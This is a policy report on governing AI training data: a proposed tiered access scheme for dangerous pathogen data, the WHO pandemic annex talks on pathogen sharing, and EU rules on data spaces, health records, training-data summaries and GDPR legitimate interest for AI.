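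Existing platforms have been shown to work for health records but not for large AI training runs. A platform with enough secure computing power for those runs would be expensive to operate, so Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to pay to build it and users to help cover its running costs.

More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on rules for early genetic engineering, and Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that more than 100 have endorsed the framework. Agreeing on which dataset belongs in which tier is harder than supporting the principle, and Bloomfield and colleagues call their own sorting preliminary.

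### Why start with new data

Bloomfield and colleagues prefer to control data because measuring how a virus behaves still takes expertise and money, while computing power and coding skill are becoming easier to obtain. Models are harder to contain than data. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open source. Chan and colleagues argue that the methods developers use to make chatbots safe transfer poorly to biological models. A chatbot can be trained to refuse a question about weapons, but a model that receives only a string of DNA may have no information about the user's intent.

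Controlling data could also make it safer to publish models. If only approved researchers can get the data needed to restore a dangerous ability, a developer has less reason to keep a model's parameters secret.

The proposal covers only newly created data. A great deal of data on dangerous viruses is already public, and nobody can recall it. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this, and say that rules for a dataset should be set before AI developers can get it. The scheme's value therefore depends on whether models will learn more from future data than from existing data. That is plausible for detailed laboratory measurements, because collection methods are advancing rapidly, but less so for plain genetic sequences, because public databases already hold so many.

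Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the paper, told Axios that developers currently have no expert-backed guidance on which data is risky. Some voluntarily exclude viral data based on their best guess about the risk. She acknowledges that nobody knows when a model might help to cause a disaster, but thinks the worst cases are bad enough to justify acting before anyone knows. This is a reasonable argument for measures that put little burden on researchers, such as registration, but a weaker one for the top tiers, where the restrictions would burden them much more.

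### GISAID: sharing with registered users

Many countries already share virus data through GISAID, a database that requires users to identify themselves. It grew out of a dispute over bird flu. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to the WHO because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. GISAID opened the following year with terms that protected contributors more than a fully public archive did. Access is free, but users must credit the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them, and they may not pass the data to anyone who hasn't registered.

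These terms persuaded many laboratories to share data before they had published their own papers on it. In the fully public archives, anyone can analyse a genome and publish before the laboratory that shared it. GISAID became the main collection of coronavirus genomes during the COVID-19 pandemic and now holds more than 15 million.

The same terms frustrate researchers who want to combine GISAID's data with other collections or publish it alongside their results. In 2021 hundreds of scientists signed an open letter asking laboratories to put coronavirus genomes in fully public archives as well.

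GISAID's enforcement of its terms has caused more serious disputes. In March 2023 a group of scientists found genetic data from the Wuhan market linked to many early COVID-19 cases. Chinese researchers had uploaded the data, which were visible only briefly. After the group published an analysis, GISAID accused the scientists of breaking its terms and temporarily suspended their access. The scientists replied that they had tried to collaborate with the Chinese team. *Science* reported the same year that other researchers had lost access after disagreements with GISAID, and that outsiders found it hard to tell who was in charge.

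GISAID's registration system resembles the access rule for BDL-1, although its terms protect contributors' credit and were not designed to prevent the misuse of viruses. Its disputes show why it matters who controls access. GISAID writes the terms, decides who has broken them and penalizes them, and a researcher who loses access during an outbreak has no obvious way to appeal.

### What countries want from the WHO annex

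GISAID's terms require users to credit contributors but do not entitle a contributing country to vaccines. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, is supposed to close that gap. Its Article 12 puts access to pathogens and the sharing of benefits "on an equal footing". Countries left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and the agreement can't open for signature until they finish the annex.

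Richer countries want new data to reach scientists fast and with few conditions, arguing that restrictions would slow research when it is most urgent. A scientist studying how a virus enters human cells, for example, needs data on human proteins as well as on the virus. In KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*, an NPR story, Amber Sholz of Germany's Leibniz Institute says that restricting some of that data creates "a huge amount of friction".

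Poorer countries want a guarantee in return for their data. Many remember that wealthy governments bought enough COVID-19 vaccine to cover their populations several times over while others waited. In November 2021, South Africa shared its data on the Omicron variant within days, and other countries responded with travel bans. At the WHO's assembly in May 2026, South Africa's representative said that "a hollow annex is worse than no annex", according to The Straits Times' *WHO states strike deal to extend talks on pandemic treaty* (2026).

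Countries have agreed that, in a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would set aside 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments for the WHO. Manufacturers would donate at least half of that share and sell the rest at cost, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*. Countries still disagree about outbreaks that fall short of a pandemic, licences to produce the products, and payments tied to revenue. Developing countries want companies to sign enforceable contracts and users to register, whereas developed countries have sometimes proposed anonymous access, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*.

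Two models for the system have been under discussion since July. Under the Africa Group's federated model, countries or regions keep the samples and raw data. Before a manufacturer can see them, it has to accept an access agreement with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO. Te Hiku controls its recordings in a similar way. The European Union's hybrid model would link existing laboratories and databases, some of them open, under common rules.

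The two have more in common than the speeches suggest. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing from Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, notes that both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, recognised databases and legally binding contracts. Both would also attach a permanent identifier to each sample and to any sequence made from it, so that people could trace where it came from and where it went. They differ on whether users must register and whether users can download raw data.

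Reports that the EU opposes contracts therefore need qualification. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the EU opposes the standard contracts that developing countries want. More than 80 of them submitted drafts in December 2025. The EU objects mainly to terms that would apply in full from the earliest research, whoever the user is and whether or not a product follows. It fears that small companies would struggle with such terms and that others would get the data elsewhere.

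Its negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls the contracts a "transactional approach". Indonesia, speaking for a group of 33 mostly developing countries, replied that wanting to know what each side has promised is not unusual.

The registration that poorer countries want would also suit biosecurity researchers. Pannu told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to risky data, but that nobody should post it "anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads it". The African proposal aims at fair distribution rather than security, but it is closer to the BDL proposal than the richer countries' position is. However, the African model would require protecting many laboratories, and a poorly funded one might be easier to steal from than a central database.

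### Attaching the conditions to products

James Love, who directs the campaign group Knowledge Ecology International, wants to regulate products instead of access to pathogen data. A company could use any sequence it found, but before selling a pandemic vaccine in a participating country, it would have to sign a contract guaranteeing a degree of equity. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026) argues that tying benefits to access gives countries little leverage, because companies can often obtain the same pathogen elsewhere. Proving that a company used a particular sequence may also be technically impractical.

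Evidence from biodiversity supports him on tracing. Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026) reports that the main public sequence databases record 34 million downloads a year, but only 16 per cent of their sequences include the country of origin. The PABS identifiers are meant to fix this for new pathogens, but they can do so only if they stay attached when people copy the data.

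The same article illustrates the risk of relying on goodwill. The Cali Fund, which opened in 2025, asks companies that profit from genetic data to contribute voluntarily. Its backers expected about $1 billion a year. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588, about 0.001% of the amount expected for one year, and no major drug or biotechnology company had paid.

Love's contracts would be compulsory, so the fund's failure doesn't count against them. Sangeeta Shashikant of Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands, has a better objection. She says that if the WHO has to seek a contract years after a company obtained the data, the company can refuse. Love would answer that a company that refused couldn't sell its vaccine. But that threat works only if governments are willing to turn away a vaccine during a pandemic, and governments in the large, rich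 markets would be under great pressure to accept it.

Pakistan's delegate gave a different reply to the claim that companies will find sequences anyway, saying at the opening of the ninth round of talks on 2 November that data being available somewhere is not the same as lawful and traceable access. Cullinan (2026) also quotes the delegate in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* as saying that countries will share confidently "when they can see what comes back". This explains why a country would upload its data quickly, a question Love's plan leaves open.

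The ninth round ended on 13 November without an agreed annex. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP story, reports that negotiators cited "significant progress" on both access and benefits and scheduled further sessions for January, February and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) restates the deadline of May 2027, a year later than the original. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand who co-chaired an independent review of the COVID-19 response, estimated in May 2026 that this could be two or three years away.

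The United States has left the WHO and is not taking part in the negotiations in Geneva. It is offering individual countries health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute compares these deals to termites in the wood of a house that is still being built. A country that has already agreed to give the United States its data has less to bargain with in the negotiations.

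### January 2020 under the new rules

Bloomfield and colleagues would lift BDL restrictions on any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak", because sharing data in real time during an outbreak can save many lives. The Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which Cullinan called the world's fastest in September, would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether COVID-19 would have qualified in its first weeks.

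Chinese scientists made the coronavirus genome public around 10 January 2020. By 13 January, the American company Moderna and its government partners had finalized the sequence for their vaccine, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. They could move this quickly partly because anyone could download the genome immediately.

Under the BDL scheme, a plain genome from a new virus of this kind would start in BDL-1. Moderna could still have downloaded it, but only with an account, and the database would have logged the download. Access might have taken a few minutes if the company had registered in advance, but much longer if it had needed a committee's approval. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves report that committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide requests for human genetic data.

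The outbreak exemption would have removed even this step, but only once somebody declared that it applied. On 12 January the WHO knew of 41 cases and one death, and China did not confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An exemption that depended on that declaration would have begun 20 days after the genome appeared and 17 days after Moderna had its sequence. To help vaccine makers, it would have to begin earlier, perhaps as soon as a new virus puts several people in hospital. Some false alarms would then lift restrictions too.

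Over the next months, laboratories measured how the virus and its variants behaved. Much of this data would normally belong in higher tiers, but the exemption as written applies to every tier for as long as the outbreak lasts. It would therefore have left most coronavirus research in 2020 unrestricted, including tests of whether vaccines still worked against new variants. The new rules could not have recalled that data afterwards. Bloomfield and colleagues don't say when restrictions would return, or whether the exemption could cover plain genomes while leaving the highest tier in place. A narrower exemption would keep more of the risky data off the internet, but would delay some vaccine researchers when their work was most urgent.

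A US rule would not have bound the Shanghai laboratory that released the genome. China's government delayed the data in 2020. The Associated Press reported in June of that year that state laboratories had decoded the genome more than a week before it became public, and that officials had forbidden them to publish it. The federated model would leave governments in control of the data, so it would need a firm deadline for sharing to prevent similar delays.

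Negotiators haven't agreed on a deadline for reporting pathogens. Developed countries want a country to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, published by Third World Network. Others want to assess the danger first, because some new viruses found in remote animal populations pose no immediate risk to people. One delegate told the group that developing countries won't accept a duty to share while richer ones refuse to share benefits early in an outbreak.

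### If sequences turn out to be enough

The BDL tiers are based on the assumption that genetic sequences alone are less risky than laboratory measurements of what a virus does. The reasoning is that cells and bodies are too complicated for a model to predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone. Bloomfield and colleagues note that several existing models use only sequences to estimate how well a virus will reproduce, which is evidence against their assumption. They say they will have to revise the framework if larger models get much better at this.

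Such a revision would be harder than moving a few datasets between tiers. Health agencies exchange sequences every day to follow outbreaks and update vaccines, and the PABS system exists largely to make countries share them faster. Stricter rules for sequences would conflict directly with the WHO's work, and older sequences would remain in public databases. Bloomfield and colleagues want researchers to train models with and without particular kinds of data and compare the results, as *Deep Ignorance* did with text. ESM3 and Evo 2 offer a start, but their developers excluded viral sequences in bulk, so the results show that viral data matters but not which kind matters most.

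### Who assigns the tiers

Scientists have reason to worry about wrong decisions. A restriction that stops one misuser may also delay many people working on treatments, and nobody can count the attacks it prevents. Bloomfield and colleagues try to limit the harm by keeping the tiers narrow, guaranteeing quick decisions and letting researchers appeal to a neutral body. They also expect consistent labelling to help defenders by making the data easier to use for training legitimate models.

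Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Under its rules, the scientist leading a project would propose a tier before collecting any data, and an expert committee would review the choice by a fixed date. The Board would handle the most worrying experiments itself. Earlier American rules required scientists to judge whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. Bloomfield and colleagues consider that too vague, and want the Board to name the virus families, types of data and quantities that each tier covers. But their current definitions use the same phrase, so the Board would have to supply most of that detail.

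They don't want the NIH to run the system permanently, because it also funds much of the research and its safety rules for genetic engineering bind only institutions that take its money. The Board's rules would also apply to private companies. If Congress is slow to act, they would let the NIH write a first version.

Both the Board and the WHO would need to decide which pathogens their rules cover, which the WHO talks have shown to be difficult. Negotiators now broadly accept that the annex should combine a list of known pathogens with criteria for new ones. They still disagree over whether the definition should be "comprised of" these two groups, as many developing countries want, or "including" them, which would leave room for others. A pathogen on both lists would be subject to both a duty to share and a duty to restrict. The outbreak exemption resolves that conflict once many people are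 falling ill, but not for a virus that scientists have just found in bats.

An American Board's decisions would not bind other countries. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules, since otherwise a laboratory could publish from wherever the rules are weakest. National bans on sending genomic data abroad make common rules harder to reach, because they sort users by country rather than by what they intend to do. Bloomfield and colleagues hope for an agreement because no country gains from the spread of dangerous AI abilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for sharing data on common terms. But that project asked countries to publish data, which is easier for outsiders to check than a promise to withhold it.

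## The European Union: common data spaces and rules for training data

The European Union can bind its 27 member states to the same data rules, which the pandemic negotiators in Geneva cannot do. It has required companies, hospitals and public bodies to share more data, and has told AI developers what they may train on and what they must disclose. EU lawmakers are now rewriting many of these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, published the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the rules on AI, data and privacy. The AI part became law in the summer of 2026, but the data part still needs the agreement of the member states and the European Parliament.

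The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025), published on the same day as the package, cites research suggesting that AI developers could exhaust public training data between 2026 and 2032. In response, the Commission wants to open up material that never reached the public web, such as medical scans, sensor readings and broadcasters' archives.

### Go-betweens, donated data and connected machines

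The Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, sets rules for two kinds of go-between. A *data intermediary* connects organisations that hold data with others that want it. It must notify a national authority, run the service through a separate legal entity, and use the data only to provide that service. A manufacturer that shares factory records through an intermediary therefore has some assurance that the intermediary won't use them to compete with it. *Data altruism* is the EU's term for giving data without payment for a purpose of general interest, such as medical research. Non-profit organisations that collect such data can join a public register.

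Neither data altruism nor data intermediation has been widely adopted. By 2025 the register of data altruism organisations had only a handful of entries. The European Commission calls data intermediation "still an emerging field" and accepts that its own rules have limited providers' growth. The neutrality rule that makes intermediaries trustworthy also prevents them from making money from the service in the most obvious way.

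The Omnibus would repeal the act, move its main provisions into the Data Act, and make the intermediaries' obligations lighter and voluntary. More companies might then enter the market, but a hospital or carmaker would have to check whether an intermediary had accepted the neutrality rule.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people and companies a right to the data their connected products generate. A farmer can have a tractor's sensor readings sent to an independent mechanic, or to a start-up training a model to predict breakdowns. The start-up may not use the readings to build a rival tractor, and the farmer can't use this right to send the readings to the largest online platforms, which EU law calls gatekeepers.

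Manufacturers worry that such requests will expose their trade secrets. The Council of the EU, where member states' governments negotiate laws, wants to let manufacturers withhold data until both sides have adopted all the necessary confidentiality measures, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). A manufacturer could then delay a request by disputing the measures. The Council would also let public bodies charge very large companies more for reusing public-sector data, which partly addresses Open Future's complaint that the biggest companies gain most from free material.

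### Fourteen data spaces

In a data space, organisations usually keep data on their own systems and share it under common rules and technical standards. The rules set out who may request which data and on what terms, so that companies don't have to negotiate everything from scratch. Between 2021 and 2024 the Commission invested €336 million in 14 of these spaces, in fields such as health, farming, energy, transport and manufacturing. It plans to spend about €100 million more from 2026 and wants to add a space for defence data.

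Spending on the data spaces is much better documented than their use. The strategy doesn't report how many organisations exchange data through the spaces or how many AI models anyone has trained with it. It mostly gives targets, such as more than 60 million cancer images by 2027 and 30 million digitised works from museums and libraries by the end of 2026. It describes the current position as "pilot projects and fragmented initiatives". The Commission now expects spaces in more mature fields, such as manufacturing and finance, to find their own funding.

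The Commission counts 477 billion tokens of text already available through its language projects and calls this comparable to leading AI training datasets. That is about the size of the Common Pile after filtering, but the small model Qwen3 8B was trained on 75 times as much. The collection may still be valuable for smaller European languages, which have little good text online.

Participation in most of the spaces is voluntary, which helps explain the slow start. A company that shares its data bears the risk immediately, but the benefit depends on what others contribute. The EU has made sharing compulsory in health.

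### One request for health records

The European Health Data Space will require hospitals, registries and other holders to provide patient data for approved research. Most of these rules apply from March 2029. A research group in Lyon could then request records from France, Spain and Finland to train a model to detect early signs of pancreatic cancer.

1. The group searches national catalogues, which describe the available datasets without revealing any records.
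2. It sends one application to the French *health data access body*, a public authority that each country must set up, and the system forwards it to the Spanish and Finnish bodies. The group explains its purpose, the data it needs and its safeguards. If anonymous data would not be enough, it must say why.
3. Each body has three months to decide, and can take three more if necessary. Training and testing algorithms for health care is a permitted purpose. Advertising is forbidden, and so is using the data to set someone's insurance premium or decide on a job offer.
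4. Once a body grants a permit, it orders the hospitals to supply the records, normally within three months. It removes people who have opted out, replaces names with codes, and normally has two months to make the data available.
5. The group trains its model on a secure platform and can download only results that contain no personal data.
6. The permit lasts for up to ten years, with one possible extension. The group must publish its results within 18 months of finishing, and the platform deletes the records within six months of the permit's expiry.

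If every step takes its full normal time, the group will wait eight months for its data. Finland has run a similar national system since 2020, and researchers there have complained about delays and costs. Genomic data will follow in March 2031.

Everyone whose records a European hospital holds will be included unless they object, unlike UK Biobank's participants, who volunteered. Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. But an objection applies only to permits granted afterwards, so a patient who opts out in 2031 could remain in the Lyon group's dataset until its permit ends, perhaps in 2039. Countries may also override the opt-out for some public bodies working on important matters such as epidemics. If some groups of patients opt out more than others, the data will become less representative, much as news sites' refusals have skewed web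 archives.

The law requires the output check that UK Biobank lacked when people exported its records. But it leaves access bodies to decide whether a trained model counts as a result without personal data. European regulators accept that some models contain personal data. If an access body decides that the Lyon model does, hospitals may not be able to install it.

A data localisation rule requires the access bodies and their platforms to store and process personal records inside the EU, with a fairly wide exception for countries whose privacy protection the Commission has judged adequate.

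### Data labs, pooling and data abroad

The Commission's strategy relies on *data labs* to connect the data spaces with AI developers. These service centres clean and label data, remove identifying details and advise small companies on the law. The first are inside the EU's publicly funded AI computing sites. Data holders decide whether to take part and who may use their data.

The Commission gives the example of a company that wants to predict faults in electric cars. It needs sensor readings from several manufacturers, which don't want to reveal them to one another. The data lab could use *federated learning*. Each manufacturer receives a copy of the model, trains it on its own computers and returns only the changed parameters. The lab then averages these parameters, usually giving more weight to manufacturers with more data. If manufacturer *k* has *n*ₖ examples out of a total of *n*,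 and its training produces parameters *w*ₖ, the new model is Σ(*n*ₖ/*n*)*w*ₖ. The lab sends this model out, and the process repeats.

This method protects trade secrets but makes the data harder to inspect. The lab never sees the records, so it can't check them for mislabelled readings or planted examples and has to infer any problems from the returned parameters. Parameters can also reveal information about the underlying data, so the Commission proposes adding techniques that let the lab compute on encrypted values.

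Competition law is another obstacle to pooling data, because rivals that exchange information may learn enough to coordinate their prices. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, recommended in his 2024 report on the European economy that authorities shield pooled training data from antitrust enforcement. The Commission promises only guidance on good practice and, if companies ask, informal advice on particular projects, which may not reassure cautious legal departments.

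The strategy also covers European data that goes abroad. The Commission planned a "toolbox" against forced localisation and data leakage for the first or second quarter of 2026 (the strategy gives both dates). The toolbox may draw on trade measures such as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which lets the EU retaliate against economic pressure. The Commission also planned guidelines in the second quarter for judging how other countries treat EU companies. By the third quarter, it intended to adopt measures to protect sensitive non-personal data, which could include industrial designs or details of power grids.

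The Commission objects to "unjustified" data localisation by other governments while keeping Europe's health records within approved territory. These positions are consistent if health records justify the restriction, but other governments can make the same argument about their own data.

### Data quality for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets data rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses borrowers or forms part of a medical device. Developers must document where their data came from and how they collected, labelled and cleaned it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended use. Developers must also look for biases that could affect people's health, safety or rights.

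Whether data is representative depends on where people will use the system. Nearly all of UK Biobank's participants are white, for instance, so a model trained on their data might estimate risks badly for some patients at a hospital in a more ethnically diverse city. Under the AI Act, the model's developer would have to identify that gap in the data and address it.

These duties will apply later than planned. The Council adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026. Clubic's *EDRi* (2026), an interview with a European network of digital rights groups, confirms that it has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) explains that the first date, 2 December, is for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and the second, 2 August, is for AI built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems originally had to comply by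 August 2026, so their deadline has moved back 16 months.

The Council and Parliament also both supported a wider legal basis for using sensitive data to find and correct bias. A developer can't tell whether a diagnostic model misses more cases in one ethnic group without knowing some patients' ethnicity. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, calls extending these checks beyond high-risk systems a sound response because bias occurs in other systems too. It notes that developers may use sensitive data only where strictly necessary. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member of Parliament who is helping to lead its work on the data part, objects that the change treats AI as safer than other processing and in need of fewer safeguards, according to IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*.

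### What a training summary reveals

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must also publish a summary of their training data. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template has three parts. The first covers the developer, the model and the approximate amount of each kind of data. The second covers sources, with large public datasets identified by name and licensed and other private data described in general terms. It also covers websites the developer crawled, data from its own users, and text generated by other models. The third covers how the developer respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

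For crawled websites, a large company must list the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content it took. If it crawled 40 million domains, it would name 4 million. A national newspaper would probably be on the list, but the owner of a small blog that wasn't listed couldn't tell whether the company had crawled it. The list also wouldn't show which of the newspaper's articles the company had used or how often it had trained the model on them.

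The Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL published a training-data summary for Apertus, an open-weight model they released in September 2025. The model's pretraining text came from public datasets, much of it filtered from Common Crawl. Outsiders can therefore identify and download the datasets and search them for a particular website or test question. A summary alone doesn't show which pages passed the developers' own filters. Checking that also requires the data-processing code, which the Apertus team published.

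The team removed pages from sites that had blocked AI crawlers by early 2025, including copies that Common Crawl had made before the block. Most developers apply an opt-out only to later crawls. Outsiders can check this claim too, because the code is published.

A company that keeps its data and code secret can fill in the same template, but outsiders could not check its answers. If it used Common Crawl, it could name the archive without listing any domains, because the domain list covers only what the company crawled itself. The template also leaves out much of what a safety tester needs. Its questions about illegal content don't cover most text on virology or computer intrusion, which is legal, so a developer need not reveal whether it removed any. Testers also can't use the summary to check whether test questions leaked into the training data. The summary is more useful to copyright owners,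 who can at least find out whom to ask.

California has a comparable law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026.

| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish | Providers of general-purpose models | Developers of generative AI that Californians can use |
| Which releases | New models since August 2025, older ones by August 2027 | Systems released or substantially changed since 2022 |
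| Web sources | The main domains that the developer crawled | Sources or owners of the datasets, with no list of domains |
| Personal data | Whether the developer used its own users' data | Whether the datasets contain personal information |
| Format | The Commission's template | The developer's choice |
| Enforcement | The Commission, which can impose fines | No penalty of its own |

California's law covers more products, because it includes specialised systems as well as general-purpose models. It also requires developers to say whether the data is copyrighted and whether they bought or licensed it. But developers can answer in general terms, and without a common format their answers are hard to compare. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it forces developers to disclose trade secrets. The EU's template is meant to avoid that problem by requiring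 less detail about private datasets, but outsiders can't examine those datasets themselves.

### Refusing text and data mining

The EU's 2019 copyright directive, adopted before chatbots were common, lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computer analysis, unless the copyright owner has opted out. For material on the public web, the opt-out must be machine-readable. Universities and other research organisations may ignore opt-outs when they mine works for scientific research. The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for detecting and respecting opt-outs.

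German courts have applied these rules to LAION, the maker of the image dataset. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued because LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from an agency whose terms prohibited automated collection. A Hamburg court dismissed the case in 2024 under the research exception. In December 2025 an appeal court agreed and also found that the agency's ban, written in ordinary English, was not machine-readable by the standards of 2021.

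How courts interpret "machine-readable" could considerably change how much text is available. In the Data Provenance Initiative's audit of C4, written terms of service restricted 45 per cent of the text, far more than robots.txt did. If only robots.txt and similar signals count, developers may use most of that 45 per cent. But language models can now read ordinary terms of service, so a court could decide that a ban in plain English was machine-readable in 2026 even if it wasn't in 2021.

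The research exception also has a weakness, because a nonprofit may collect works for research and publish the collection, as LAION did, and companies may then train commercial products on it. Each company still needs its own legal basis, but the copyright owner has to find out which companies used the work. The mining rules also might not cover everything that happens during training. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about song lyrics and found that the mining exception did not extend to lyrics that a model had memorised and could reproduce.

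### May a company train on personal data without asking?

The most bitter dispute over the Omnibus concerns personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires one of six legal grounds for every use of personal data. Consent is one, and *legitimate interest* is another. A company that relies on legitimate interest must pass three tests (European Law Blog, 2026). The interest must be lawful, real and precisely defined, the company must need the data to serve it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

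Suppose a retailer wants to train a chatbot on ten years of customers' messages. "Answering questions about warranties" is a specific enough interest to test, while "developing AI" would be too vague. The narrower interest also limits which messages the retailer needs. Messages about warranties would pass the second test, necessity, but a customer's explanation that she missed a delivery because of chemotherapy probably would not. The retailer then has to consider what customers expected when they wrote and what harm could follow if the chatbot repeated their words.

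Developers can already rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, depending on the case, according to a 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators. If people's rights seem to outweigh the company's interest, the company can add protective measures that may change the outcome (EDPB, 2024). These measures must go beyond what the law already requires and suit the particular model.

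The Commission proposed a new GDPR article, 88c, that would let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. Its version kept the necessity and balancing tests and added an unconditional right to object, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*.

Member states changed position on the clause several times. Their February 2026 draft kept it, but Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that a draft of 15 April explicitly opposed it. In May the clause appeared only as a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but creates no rule of its own. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and restored the clause as Article 88 bis on 3 September. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced agreement on the whole data part on 21 October.

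Supporters say the clause gives companies legal certainty. The industry group EAIF (2026) welcomes it for clarifying that developers may rely on legitimate interest. *Kraj cookie bannera?* (2026), in the Croatian business magazine Lider, reports that supporters also argue European companies need more data to build their own models and depend less on American ones. In The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, the Irish minister Helen McEntee says the agreement simplifies the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy".

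noyb, an Austrian privacy group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the agreement "digital expropriation". noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that using personal data in the context of AI would become lawful automatically, even for people who have never dealt with an AI company and for messages they wrote decades ago. This overstates what the Council agreed. The text specifies that developing or operating an AI system is not a legitimate interest by itself, as TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l'UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l'AI* (2026) explains, so a company would still have to say why it needs the data and how it weighed the effects on people.

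noyb is on firmer ground about safeguards. The Council dropped the unconditional right to object and referred instead to Article 21 of the GDPR, which already applies. Under that article, people must give reasons related to their own situation, and a company with sufficiently compelling grounds can refuse. An objection also does little good once a model has learned from the data.

Schrems also argues that the GDPR normally permits data use for a purpose, such as preventing fraud, while this clause refers to a technology that companies can use for almost anything (The Paypers, *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, 2026). He fears that personalised advertising that now requires consent could become lawful without it if a company used AI. The balancing test should prevent the worst cases, but national regulators would have to enforce it against companies with large legal departments.

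The analysis on the European Law Blog, which covers the Council's draft of 2 October, raises the same concern more cautiously. The clause leaves all three tests in place, but lawmakers would have partly answered the first one in advance for a whole group of technologies, and that answer could influence the other two. In the retailer's case, if building a chatbot is an acceptable interest in itself, almost any message could help to improve it, so the necessity test excludes very little. The sentence in the agreed text that AI is not a legitimate interest by itself partly meets this objection, though it would be more effective in the article than in a recital.

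The clause may not provide much certainty either. It covers the "operation" of AI, a term that neither the AI Act nor the Omnibus defines. The October draft used "technical operation" and "deployment" elsewhere, so companies had to guess whether the three terms meant the same thing. The difference affects people who have never used the system. If an employee pastes a colleague's email into a chatbot, "operation" seems to include what the chatbot's provider does with it, and the colleague has had no chance to object. CERRE also criticised the undefined term, and pointed out that the Commission's version did not account for third parties' interests, for instance when a social network licenses its users' posts to a separate AI developer. The Council has since corrected that omission.

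Lider reports that regulators consider the clause unnecessary because legitimate interest is already available. Its main practical effect might be to stop a national authority from completely rejecting legitimate interest as a ground for AI. In the Clubic interview, Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi says the Commission never really showed that companies' problems came from the law rather than from poor enforcement.

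The two sides also disagree about who would benefit. noyb expects the largest American companies to gain most, since they hold decades of Europeans' messages and can afford the computing power to use them. Neither side offers an estimate, and the Commission did not assess the effect on fundamental rights. The Council was willing to let public bodies charge the largest companies more for public-sector data, but its clause on personal data applies equally to start-ups and gatekeepers.

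### Sensitive details and coded records

The GDPR gives extra protection to information about health, religion, ethnicity and similar matters. Anyone who scrapes the web will collect some of it by accident, for example in forum posts about depression. The Omnibus would permit developers to process whatever remains after a genuine effort to remove it. The October draft excluded sensitive details that people give directly to an AI system while using it, so a company couldn't treat a user's medical questions as data collected by accident. The general clause on legitimate interest has no such exclusion.

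The Omnibus also deals with *pseudonymised* records, in which codes replace names. The Commission proposed that such records not count as personal data for an organisation without the means to identify anyone, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The Council kept the existing definition of personal data and added an article on when coded records fall under it. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that this follows a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The same file can be personal data for the hospital that holds the key to the codes, but not for an independent company that has no reasonable way to identify the patients.

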